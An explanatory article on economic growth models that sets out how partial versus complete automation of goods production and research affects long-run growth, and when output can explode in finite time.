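# Complete and asymptotic automation in growth theory, and the conditions for infinite output in finite time

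## How growth models represent automation and explosive growth

Growth theory is the study of why output per person rises over time, and how fast. Charles Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Each of these technologies moved some work from people to machines. Many economists treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a continuation of this process, and ask what their models imply if automation goes much further or becomes complete.

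In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide the production of new ideas into many tasks. If machines take over 99 per cent of those tasks and stop there, people end up richer, but the long-run growth rate returns to what it was. If machines take over every task, output can reach infinity at a finite date. This difference depends on how the model combines tasks and what it assumes about capital and ideas.

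### Output, capital and ideas

Write Y for a year's output, K for the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L for labour. People consume part of Y and save the rest, and what they save becomes new capital. If they save a constant share s, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out each year, the stock changes by

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

per year. Aghion and his co-authors hold s fixed throughout. That is less crude than it looks: Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a long survey written partly for non-economists, point out that saving rates in developed countries have been very roughly constant over the past century.

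Saving alone cannot keep an economy growing, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it than the last one had and so adds less output. Suppose labour is fixed, output is the cube root of capital, people save 20 per cent of output (s), and 5 per cent of capital wears out each period (δ). At K = 1, saving is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so the capital stock grows. At K = 8, output is 2, saving and wear are both 0.4, and growth stops. Doubling the saving rate would only move the stopping point to a K of about 22.6 and an output of about 2.8.

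In these models, ideas (designs, recipes and methods) keep output per person rising. The stock of ideas is denoted *A*. Unlike capital, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the code only once.

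A replication argument shows that doubling capital and labour is enough to double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. To double its output of computer chips, a firm can build a second factory identical to the first, with the same materials and equally skilled workers, and reuse the same chip design. If the firm also doubles its stock of useful designs, output more than doubles. As Jones (2004) stresses in *Growth and Ideas*, these increasing returns follow directly from nonrivalry, and they give idea-based models their potential for runaway growth. This potential is ordinarily unrealised because labour does not accumulate the way capital and ideas do.

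### Zeira's model

Much of the work on automation and growth starts from a model by Joseph Zeira. The original paper was about differences between countries. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital, and showed that only countries with high productivity adopt them. In the stripped-down form that growth theorists use, output comes from n tasks multiplied together:

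Y = A · X1^a1 · X2^a2 · … · Xn^an

The exponents add up to one, and each measures how important its task is. A person can do one unit of any task. Once somebody has automated a task, one unit of capital can do a unit of it instead. Suppose the tasks are equally important and machines do a share b of them. Spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the labour evenly over the others, and the expression collapses, apart from an unimportant constant, to

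Y = A · K^b · L^(1 − b)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function, which is standard in introductory economics, but here the exponent b measures the extent of automation. The capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, equals b, so it rises one for one with automation.

Automation also raises growth through a multiplier. If better ideas raise output by 1 per cent and the saving rate is constant, capital eventually rises by 1 per cent too. This adds a further b per cent to output, where b is the share of tasks done by machines, which brings still more capital, and so on. The sum 1 + b + b² + … equals 1/(1 − b). If ideas improve at rate g and the labour force is constant, long-run growth is therefore g/(1 − b). With g at 1 per cent a year, growth is 1.5 per cent when machines do a third of the tasks, 10 per cent when they do nine-tenths, and 100 per cent when they do 99 in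 a hundred. Growth rises steadily more steeply as b rises, with no sign here that the final 1 per cent matters more than the rest.

People automated a great deal of work during the twentieth century. In Zeira's model, this should have raised both growth and the capital share, but for most of the period neither rose. Aghion and colleagues describe an explanation from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which the automated share of tasks can stay constant if people invent new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead change how tasks combine, dropping the feature of Zeira's formula that lets a large enough quantity of one task make up for a scarcity of any other.

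### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In a market, if the relative price of one item falls by 1 per cent, buyers raise the relative quantity they purchase by σ per cent. σ is zero for left and right shoes, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price, and high for factory-made and handmade goods.

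As a good becomes more plentiful, the share of income people spend on it falls if σ is below one, rises if σ is above one, and stays the same if σ is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek use food as their example of the first case. When food was scarcer, its sellers could charge so much more for it that people spent a larger share of their income on it, and the share fell as food became plentiful. Factory goods are an example of the second case, because people spent a larger share of their income on them as they became plentiful.

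Two tasks are enough to see the consequences for output. Give them equal weight and combine them by

Y = [½·X1^ρ + ½·X2^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which approaches the Cobb–Douglas form as the elasticity σ approaches one. In this example, the economy starts with one unit of each task, so output is also one. Machines then raise the quantity of task 1 while task 2 stays fixed.

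| Quantity of task 1 | Output, σ = ½ | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is one-half, output cannot pass 2 however much of task 1 there is. When σ is 1, output rises without limit, but only with the square root of task 1. When σ is 2, output also rises without limit and becomes nearly proportional to task 1. Task 2 is then unnecessary, since 100 units of task 1 and none of task 2 still produce 25 units of output, compared with zero for the other two values of σ. At 100 units of task 1, buyers spend 1 per cent of their money on it when σ is one-half, 50 per cent when σ is 1, and 91 per cent when σ is 2.

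Tasks are weak links when σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, state the limiting case, in which the output of every task but one is infinite and total output is still finite, limited by the remaining task. Computing is the standard example. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person at a desk now has 100 million times as many transistors available as someone in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, because people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Computers have become enormously cheaper and spread everywhere, yet their share of national income is still only a few per cent.

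Aghion and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for assuming that σ is below one, at least in research. If it were above one, human researchers would not be a necessary input, and ordinary capital accumulation would be enough to cause explosive growth without further automation. The argument is suggestive but does not establish the value of σ, and the measured values strongly affect how close to complete automation must be before growth takes off.

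### From tasks to capital and labour

Now let there be a whole continuum of tasks, lined up from 0 to 1, with X(i) the quantity of task i:

Y = [∫ X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before

Machines can do the tasks from 0 up to b, while people can do any task. The model omits ideas, A, for now because they would only multiply the whole expression.

The first step is to allocate the inputs. The tasks are alike, and extra units of any one of them add less and less, so the best plan is to spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital. Each human task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Put these quantities into the integral, and it becomes a sum of two terms:

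Y = [b·(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)·(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Next, collect the powers of b. The first term equals b^(1 − ρ)·K^ρ, which is the same as (B·K)^ρ if B stands for b^((1 − ρ)/ρ). From the definition of ρ, the exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ works out at −1/(1 − σ). The labour term goes the same way with 1 − b in place of b. The result is

Y = F(BK, CL) = [(BK)^ρ + (CL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

B = b^(−1/(1 − σ)), C = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

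Production from a continuum of tasks reduces to a function of two inputs, capital multiplied by B and labour multiplied by C. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, an increase in b, the share of tasks that are automated, raises C and lowers B. Automation therefore has the same effect on output as making every worker more productive and every machine slightly less productive.

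Automation here acts like an improvement in workers, which surprises most people because automation puts machines to new uses. The result is easier to see by comparing output to average speed on a road. When σ is one-half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = ∫ 1/X(i) di. This is also the formula for the average speed Y on a road made of many equal stretches, each covered at speed X(i), because the time for the trip is the sum of the times for the stretches. If capital is so abundant that the automated stretches take no time, only a fraction 1 − b of the road is left. The whole workforce has moved there, so it covers that part at speed L/(1 − b). The trip takes (1 − b)²/L, and the average speed is L/(1 − b)². One factor of 1/(1 − b) comes from having less road to cover by hand, and the other from concentrating the same workers on it. When b is 0.99, each factor is 100, so each worker produces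 as much as 10,000 workers would without automation.

For capital, the two effects work in the opposite direction. The automated stretches together take b²/K, which rises with b because there are more stretches and each gets fewer machines. Automation dilutes capital in this sense, but when machines are plentiful, the increase is small compared with the benefit of automating more.

Making more tasks automatable can raise output only if there is enough capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the later and shorter version of the survey, gives the condition as K/b ≥ L/(1 − b), where b is the share of tasks that can be automated. There must be at least as much capital for each automatable task as labour for each task that only people can do. With less capital, it is better to have people do some of the tasks that machines could do. People and machines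 are then interchangeable at the margin and output is K + L, so making more tasks automatable adds nothing.

The table describes an example economy with 1,000 units of capital, one unit of labour and σ = 0.5. The last column gives the level output would approach if capital grew without limit while b stayed fixed.

| Automated share b | B | C | Output with K = 1,000 | Ceiling as K grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
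| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 10,000 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 1 | – | – | 1,001 | none |

With today's capital, raising b from 0.99 to 1 increases output by only 8 per cent, whereas the previous step increases it tenfold. But the last column shows a ceiling for any b below one, and complete automation removes it because capital can then keep accumulating without running short of other inputs.

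The same figures show why automation need not raise capital's share of income. That share is 7 per cent when b is 0.9 and 91 per cent when b is 0.99. But if b stays at 0.99 and the capital stock grows a thousandfold, to a million, the share drops below 1 per cent, because what machines produce has become so cheap. Aghion and his co-authors describe a race between these two forces. Automation raises capital's share by giving machines more tasks, while capital accumulation lowers it by making the output of those tasks cheaper. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank in much the same way while tractors made farming more productive.

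All of this depends on σ being below one. As σ approaches one, the model becomes Zeira's. Above one, automation has the opposite effects on B and C. With σ at two, for example, B equals b and C equals 1 − b, so automation acts like better capital and worse labour, and there is no ceiling even when people keep most of the tasks.

### Where new ideas come from

So far ideas have simply existed. To say where they come from, the models add a second production function, for new ideas per year:

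dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

R is research input, which for most of history has meant researchers. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas found in a year. If λ is below one, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make new ideas easier to find, as calculus did in physics, and negative if new ideas become harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

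Growth depends on proportional improvement, so divide both sides by A. The growth rate of ideas is R^λ / A^(1 − φ). If φ is below one, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The quantity 1 − φ therefore measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For growth to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate, which gives

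growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Semi-endogenous growth comes from people's research, but it lasts only as long as research input keeps growing. In the long run, that has required a growing population.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. In the United States, research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen. Jones reports that these series fit a 1 − φ of about 3 if λ is one, which puts φ near −2. For Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, the corresponding figure is only about 0.2, so research productivity declines more gently. Even so, keeping chip density growing by 35 per cent a year took 18 times as much research at the end of the period the estimate covers as in the early 1970s.

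At the economy-wide estimate, a research workforce growing by 1 per cent a year supports only a third of 1 per cent of growth in ideas, so most of the actual growth of 2 per cent came from other sources. Jones attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to rising schooling, falling misallocation of talent and a growing share of people in research, none of which can continue for ever.

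Research consists of tasks too, and the reduction to two inputs applies to it unchanged. If machines perform a share b of research tasks and S people do the rest, research input is

R = F(BK, CS)

with the same B and C. This is enough to account for the two outcomes in Aghion and his co-authors' model. Take σ at one-half again and raise b from zero to 0.99 once and for all. As capital accumulates, research input climbs towards 10,000 times the number of researchers. With λ at one and 1 − φ at 3, the stock of ideas ends up about 21.5 times as large as it would have been, that being the cube root of 10,000. This is an enormous gain. But a constant multiple of S grows at the same rate as S, so the long-run growth formula gives the answer it gave before. (If φ were exactly one, growth would depend on the amount of research and not on its growth, and the same change would speed up growth for good.)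 With b at one, the input that holds research back is gone. Research input then grows with capital, capital grows with output, and output grows with ideas.

### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two of the several meanings of "singularity". In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. People who predict a singularity do not always make clear which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues classify Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast as Type II and Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in about 2045 as Type I.

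The simplest equation with a finite-time singularity has one variable:

dA/dt = A^(1 + ε)

If dA/dt = A^(1+ε), the growth rate of A is A^ε. When ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When ε is even slightly positive, the growth rate rises as A grows.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side, A^(−1 − ε) dA = dt, and integrate from the starting value A0. This gives A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε) = ε·t, and rearranging,

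A(t) = [A0^(−ε) − ε·t]^(−1/ε)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks by ε every year. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. That happens at

t* = 1/(ε·A0^ε)

Since A0^ε is the initial growth rate, the blow-up date is one divided by the product of ε and that rate. If an economy initially grows at 2 per cent a year and ε is one-half, the blow-up occurs after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. It occurs after 50 years if ε is one, and after 1,000 years if ε is 0.05.

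The next table compares the 100-year case with an exponential path and a Type I path. All three start at 1 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year. On the Type I path, shown in the middle column, the growth rate itself rises by 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Type I | Type II (ε = ½) | Growth rate on the Type II path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4 | 4% |
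| 90 | 6.0 | 156 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 7.2 | 514 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 595 | infinite | – |

The three paths are indistinguishable for the first decade, and the Type I path is ahead of the Type II path for the first ninety years. The labels describe how a path ends and are a poor guide to how fast an economy grows over any given period before then.

Output can double infinitely many times in a finite period if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with the case ε = 1, in which the growth rate doubles whenever output does. If the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period, the third a quarter, and so on, so all the doublings together take two periods. In the table's example, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before: 29 years, then 21, then 15. Trammell and Korinek add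 that basic physics rules out infinite output, but that an economy could follow such a path for a while before something else constrains it.

The sign of ε determines whether growth explodes, and the record of human research implies that ε is negative. With a fixed amount of research, the idea production function has the same form as the one-variable equation, with φ in place of 1 + ε, so a singularity would need φ above one. The economy-wide estimate is near −2. On that estimate, if the number of researchers were fixed and ideas initially grew at 2 per cent a year, the stock of ideas would take more than a century to double, and growth would fall to 0.3 per cent by the hundredth year. Automating all research could change this result without changing φ. The research input, R, would no longer be fixed, because it would consist of capital, and better ideas raise the output that people invest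 in capital. The stock of ideas, A, would then affect its own growth through both φ and R, and the effect through R can be enough to make ε positive.

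## What happens when every task is automated

Machines could take over every task in making goods, every task in research, or both. Trammell and Korinek, who published a shorter survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, compare all three cases. They find that automating goods production speeds up growth under almost any set of standard assumptions. Automating research alone could change long-run growth only modestly or cause a singularity.

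### Machines make all the goods

When the automated share b equals one, no human task is left to act as a weak link, and output is A·(K + L). In the earlier example economy, with 1,000 units of capital and one of labour, workers already receive only about a thousandth of income. As capital accumulates and their part shrinks further, what remains is

Y = A·K

Economists call this the AK model. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out, capital grows at s·A − δ. Output grows at that rate plus g, the growth rate of A:

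growth rate of Y = g + s·A − δ

Capital no longer has diminishing returns, because a new machine needs no worker and the millionth adds as much as the first.

A technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses the example of an A of 0.5, meaning that it takes two dollars' worth of machines to produce one dollar of output a year. If the economy saves 20 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year, capital grows by 5 per cent a year forever, even without new ideas. This is fast for a rich country, but it is ordinary exponential growth. If A were 0.2, the economy would add machines worth 4 per cent of the stock each year and lose 5 per cent, so capital would grow only once better ideas had raised A above 0.25.

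An explosion requires A to keep rising. The table compares an economy in which A rises by 2 per cent a year with one in which it stays constant. A starts at 0.5 in both.

| Year | Growth rate, A rising | Output, A rising | Output, A fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 13% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 24% | 1,200 | 12 |
| 75 | 42% | 3.8 million | 43 |
| 100 | 71% | 3.7 trillion | 148 |

This is a Type I explosion, because A is finite at every date and so the growth rate is too. Once s·A is much larger than the other terms, the growth rate itself grows at about 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years.

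When machines do everything, ideas that help only workers do not count towards g, because labour hardly matters to output any more. Rich countries have mostly advanced through technology that makes workers more productive, which is profitable while labour is the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on work by Daron Acemoglu, expect inventors to switch to improving machines once labour stops holding output back, because that will then be more profitable. If inventors did not switch, A would stay constant and growth would be exponential.

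The assumption of a fixed saving rate is fairly harmless. With A at 0.5 and wear at 5 per cent, a machine earns its owner 45 per cent a year, which is a strong reason to save. In the standard theory of saving, consumption grows at (interest rate − impatience)/η, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 2 per cent a year and η at 2, consumption grows by 21.5 per cent a year, and people save about 53 per cent of output instead of 20. Trammell and Korinek show that for any fixed η, consumption growth keeps rising as A rises, so people never cut their saving fast enough to prevent the explosion. They could do so only if η itself rose without limit, and quickly enough, as they became rich. Who owns the capital could shift the saving rate in either direction. People who live on capital income currently save more than people who live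 on wages, but some models give most of the capital to retirees, who are keener to spend.

Capital can also grow this way if machines make only other machines, but consumption may not keep pace. If labour is a weak link in making consumer goods, consumption can rise only as fast as workers become more productive, however many machines there are. In the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution σ is one, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate, and labour keeps a constant share of income. If that fraction is one third, consumption grows 1.7 per cent when capital grows 5 per cent.

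### Machines do all the research

Now suppose that goods still need people but research does not. Aghion and colleagues simplify by letting goods depend only on ideas and labour, so that Y = A·L. All capital goes into research, which makes research input R equal to K. The economy then has two equations:

dA/dt = K^λ · A^φ

dK/dt = s·A·L − δ·K

Workers build the machines, so machines can no longer multiply by themselves, and capital has to follow output, A·L. If output grows steadily, the ratio of capital to output settles at s/(δ + growth rate of output). With a saving rate (s) of 20 per cent, depreciation (δ) of 5 per cent and output growth of 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.2/0.07, or about 2.9. If the ratio is lower than this, saving exceeds what is needed to maintain it, and it rises. If it is higher, depreciation and output growth bring it down.

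Since K is roughly proportional to A·L, put A·L in its place in the idea production function and divide by A:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(λ − (1 − φ))

A 1 per cent larger stock of ideas now has two effects. It raises output, and with it capital and research input, by 1 per cent, which raises the growth rate of ideas by λ per cent. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers that rate by 1 − φ per cent. With a constant population, growth accelerates if λ is larger than 1 − φ and slows if it is smaller. The growth of ideas therefore follows the one-variable equation for a singularity, with ε equal to λ − (1 − φ).

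This argument assumes that capital stays proportional to output, which holds only while growth is steady. In an explosion, growth accelerates. At a growth rate of 100 per cent a year, the same formula gives a ratio of capital to output of 0.2/1.05, or 0.19. The capital required for research would therefore lag behind output, which might be enough to prevent a singularity.

Aghion and colleagues close the gap for the case in which λ is one and φ is above zero. They write both equations as growth rates:

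growth rate of A = (K/A) · A^φ

growth rate of K = s·L·(A/K) − δ

Eventually, ideas grow faster than capital. If they grew at the same rate, K/A would be constant, and so would the growth rate of capital. But the term A^φ would make the growth rate of ideas rise, so the two rates could not stay equal. Capital cannot keep growing faster than ideas either, because a rising K/A lowers the growth rate of capital and raises that of ideas. Once ideas grow faster, A/K rises, which raises the growth rate of capital, and the growth rate of ideas is higher still.

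To find out whether growth rises fast enough for a singularity, they set δ to zero and s·L to one and multiply the two growth rates together. K/A and A/K cancel, which leaves

(growth rate of A) · (growth rate of K) = A^φ

The growth rate of A is the larger of the two, so its square must be more than A^φ, and

growth rate of A > A^(φ/2)

If the two sides were equal, this would be the one-variable equation with ε = φ/2, whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Ideas grow faster than that, so they reach infinity sooner. For example, if φ = 1/2 and A and K start at 1, then ε = 1/4 and the singularity occurs within four periods.

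Capital's lag therefore halves the exponent, from φ to φ/2, which delays the explosion but does not prevent it. For other values of λ, the exponent becomes (λ − (1 − φ))/(1 + λ), which is positive when λ > 1 − φ, the same condition that applies when capital keeps up.

Aghion and colleagues introduce automated research as an even stronger source of acceleration than automated goods production. This is true when φ is above zero, but they also say that the explosion does not happen when φ is zero or below, and that much of the evidence points to low values. They give two reasons why φ might be low, with different implications for AI. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before reaching the frontier, a burden that a machine able to absorb far more knowledge might escape. The other is that people find the easy ideas first, and a more capable researcher does not add to the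 supply of ideas left to find.

### How close research comes to the threshold

When growth is steady, λ/(1 − φ) equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research input. Automated research can cause explosive growth only if this ratio exceeds one. λ and φ are hard to estimate separately from historical data, but economists can estimate the ratio without doing so.

For the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about 1/3, the reciprocal of the idea difficulty of about 3 given earlier. The estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. At this value, automating research does not cause an explosion, and with a constant population it does not even sustain exponential growth.

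The estimate treats every decline in output per researcher as a sign that ideas have become harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the decline comes from a fall in the average researcher's ability. Research's share of the American labour force has tripled since the 1960s, and if the ablest people went into research first, this expansion lowered the average. The same effect need not apply to automated research, because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system without lowering average ability.

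Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings. Researchers who leave research earn about 8 per cent less than those who stay, which suggests that those close to leaving are less able than average. Graduates' earnings have also spread out since 1960, while the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10 to 37 per cent. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, earnings spread out because colleges admitted people with a wider range of ability. On that basis, they estimate that average researcher ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because college education expanded.

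The weakest step is the assumption that selection explains the whole increase in the spread of earnings. But the model implies a change in the graduate wage premium that is close to an independent estimate. In a later appendix under the same title, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021 and add evidence from patents. Among patents granted in the same year, those by inventors who first patented in the 2010s drew about 43 per cent fewer citations than those by inventors who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience could account for part of this gap.

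Correcting for ability multiplies the ratio by 1.85. Trammell and Korinek report the corrected figure as about 3/5, roughly 1.85 times 1/3, which is still well below the threshold of one. In their own example, Ekerdt and Wu instead count researchers, whose number grew by about 2.6 per cent a year, and assume that productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year. Their ratio is therefore about 0.58 before the correction and 1.08 after it, just over the threshold.

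The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of productivity. A 49 per cent fall over 57 years is a decline of about 1.2 per cent a year, so effective research input grew by about 1.4 per cent a year. The corrected ratio exceeds one only if productivity grew faster than that, and would be about 0.7 if productivity grew by 1 per cent a year. The evidence for the whole economy leans against an explosion from automated research alone, but less strongly than the figure of 1/3 suggests.

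Semiconductors are far above the threshold, since the idea difficulty of 0.2 for Moore's Law corresponds to a ratio of about 5. If machines did all research and chips were the only thing research needed, growth could easily explode. But this ratio is too high if chips also benefited from advances in materials, optics or software made elsewhere, because the estimate is based on attributing all progress in chips to the chip industry's own research. Software research may also be above the threshold, but only for progress in software itself.

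Automated research could also have a different ratio from human research, even in the same field. Trammell and Korinek give reasons to expect a higher one. Human researchers have separate brains that communicate slowly, while a research budget spent on machines could buy one larger, well-integrated system, which might raise λ. And if ideas get harder to find partly because a human mind can combine only a few existing ideas at once, large AI models might face a lower 1 − φ. But research may need information that only real economic activity generates. Many virtual researchers would then have to wait for the economy to grow before they could learn much more.

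Growth may have stayed level because ideas are getting harder to find, but it could also be that research is extremely hard to speed up by adding researchers, for instance because one experiment must finish before the next can start. In that case, the growth rate of ideas would have a ceiling. Automation could bring growth up to the ceiling sooner, but growth could go higher only if better technology also raised the ceiling.

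### What automated research does below the threshold

When λ is less than 1 − φ, growth in the long run still depends on population growth, but each extra person contributes more. Call the growth rate of population n. With human researchers, ideas grow at n·λ/(1 − φ), or n/3 if the ratio is 1/3. When machines do the research, these ideas also raise output and capital, and so research input. That brings another third of n/3, then a third of that, and so on:

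n/3 + n/9 + n/27 + … = n/2

When all research is automated, the general formula for long-run growth is n·λ/((1 − φ) − λ), where n is population growth. If λ/(1 − φ) is 1/3, automating all research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of population growth. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent. If the ratio were 3/5, it would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would fall to zero in either case.

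The change is larger at first because a lot of capital moves into research. To see how long such a surge could last, suppose that λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, and that research input jumps tenfold when every task is automated, then grows in line with output. The population grows by 1 per cent a year throughout.

| Year | Growth of ideas, automated research | Stock of ideas, automated research | Stock of ideas, human research |
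|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 25 | 1.5% | 1.70 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.53 | 1.40 |

Growth starts at ten times its old rate and is still about twice the old rate a century later. Such a surge can therefore matter more than the long-run growth rate to anyone alive when it begins.

A tenfold jump is a reasonable assumption. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock had been doubling roughly every ten months. If that continued and all the chips went into research, total research input would grow tenfold in under three years. Spending could also rise, since information-processing equipment takes less than 2 per cent of American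 output.

The surge could also become permanent, because faster research should bring sooner the machines that can do all the work of making goods, if such machines are possible. Automated research too weak to cause an explosion on its own could then lead to one by completing the automation of the rest of the economy.

### Machines do both

When machines make all the goods and do all the research, capital grows at the rate s·A − δ and also serves as research input. Trammell and Korinek find that growth is then hyperbolic, their term for a Type II explosion, no matter how hard ideas are to find.

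A short calculation shows why. Leave out wear, which becomes negligible once A is large. The two equations are

dA/dt = K^λ · A^φ

dK/dt = s·A·K

Divide the first by the second, so that time drops out, and collect the terms in A on one side:

A^(1 − φ) dA = (1/s) · K^(λ − 1) dK

Integrating both sides gives A^(2 − φ) on the left and K^λ on the right, apart from constants. As the economy grows, A therefore becomes proportional to K^ε, where

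ε = λ / (1 + (1 − φ))

Substituting this into the equation for capital makes dK/dt proportional to K^(1 + ε), which is the one-variable equation again. As ideas become harder to find, ε gets smaller but stays positive, so output still reaches infinity at a finite date.

If only research is automated and workers still make the goods, 1 per cent more ideas eventually brings 1 per cent more capital, with no further effect. When machines make the goods too, better ideas raise the growth rate of capital, and capital would keep growing even if ideas stood still. Research input therefore eventually grows fast enough to more than offset the difficulty of finding new ideas, for any fixed degree of difficulty.

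The explosion does come later if ideas get harder to find. The calculations in the table use a λ of one and an initial capital growth rate of 5 per cent a year on the path just derived.

| Idea difficulty (1 − φ) | ε | Years to the singularity, both automated | Singularity with research alone automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 24 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | No, borderline |
| 3 | 0.25 | 80 | No |
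| 10 | 0.09 | 220 | No |

At a difficulty of 3, close to the economy-wide estimate, automating both turns modest growth into a singularity. At a difficulty of 10, the singularity still occurs but takes more than two centuries.

This result holds however hard ideas are to find, as long as the difficulty stays constant. If the number of useful discoveries is finite, the difficulty must eventually rise without limit. Progress then stops, and the economy returns to Y = A·K with a constant A, so output grows exponentially. If there is a limit to how fast research can go, A grows at a bounded rate and the explosion is Type I. Scarce land or energy could also restrain growth.

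The next table lists the outcomes, with n again standing for population growth.

| Tasks that machines take over | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All goods production | A constant, s·A above δ | Constant growth at s·A − δ |
| All goods production | A grows at a constant rate | Type I explosion |
| All research | λ < 1 − φ | A surge, then long-run growth in ideas at n·λ/((1 − φ) − λ) |
| All research | λ = 1 − φ | Constant growth if the population is constant, Type I explosion if it grows |
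| All research | λ > 1 − φ | Type II explosion |
| All goods production and all research | λ above zero, any constant 1 − φ | Type II explosion |

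## What happens when some tasks are never automated

All the outcomes in that table depend on machines taking over every task in goods production, in research or in both. Suppose instead that the automated share b rises once, to 99 per cent, and stays there because one task in a hundred always needs a person. If σ and φ are both below one, growth does not explode. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain that labour is then the scarce input and determines long-run growth, however plentiful machines become.

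### A ceiling on research

With S researchers, research input is

R = [(BK)^ρ + (CS)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and ρ is negative because σ is below one. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the capital term fades out as K grows. What remains is

R = C·S = S·(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

No amount of capital can push research input above this ceiling. Goods production has the same ceiling, with the whole workforce L in place of S. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the number of researchers. The last two columns show how much larger the stock of ideas eventually becomes if λ = 1 and the idea difficulty 1 − φ = 3.

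| Automated share b | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Gain in ideas, σ = 0.5 | Gain in ideas, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 | 21.5 times | 9.0 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 19,300 | 100 times | 27 times |

These gains raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If research input permanently becomes M times as large, the growth rate of ideas, R^λ/A^(1 − φ), is at first M^λ times as high. It returns to its old value once A^(1 − φ) has also risen by a factor of M^λ, which means A has risen by a factor of M^(λ/(1 − φ)).

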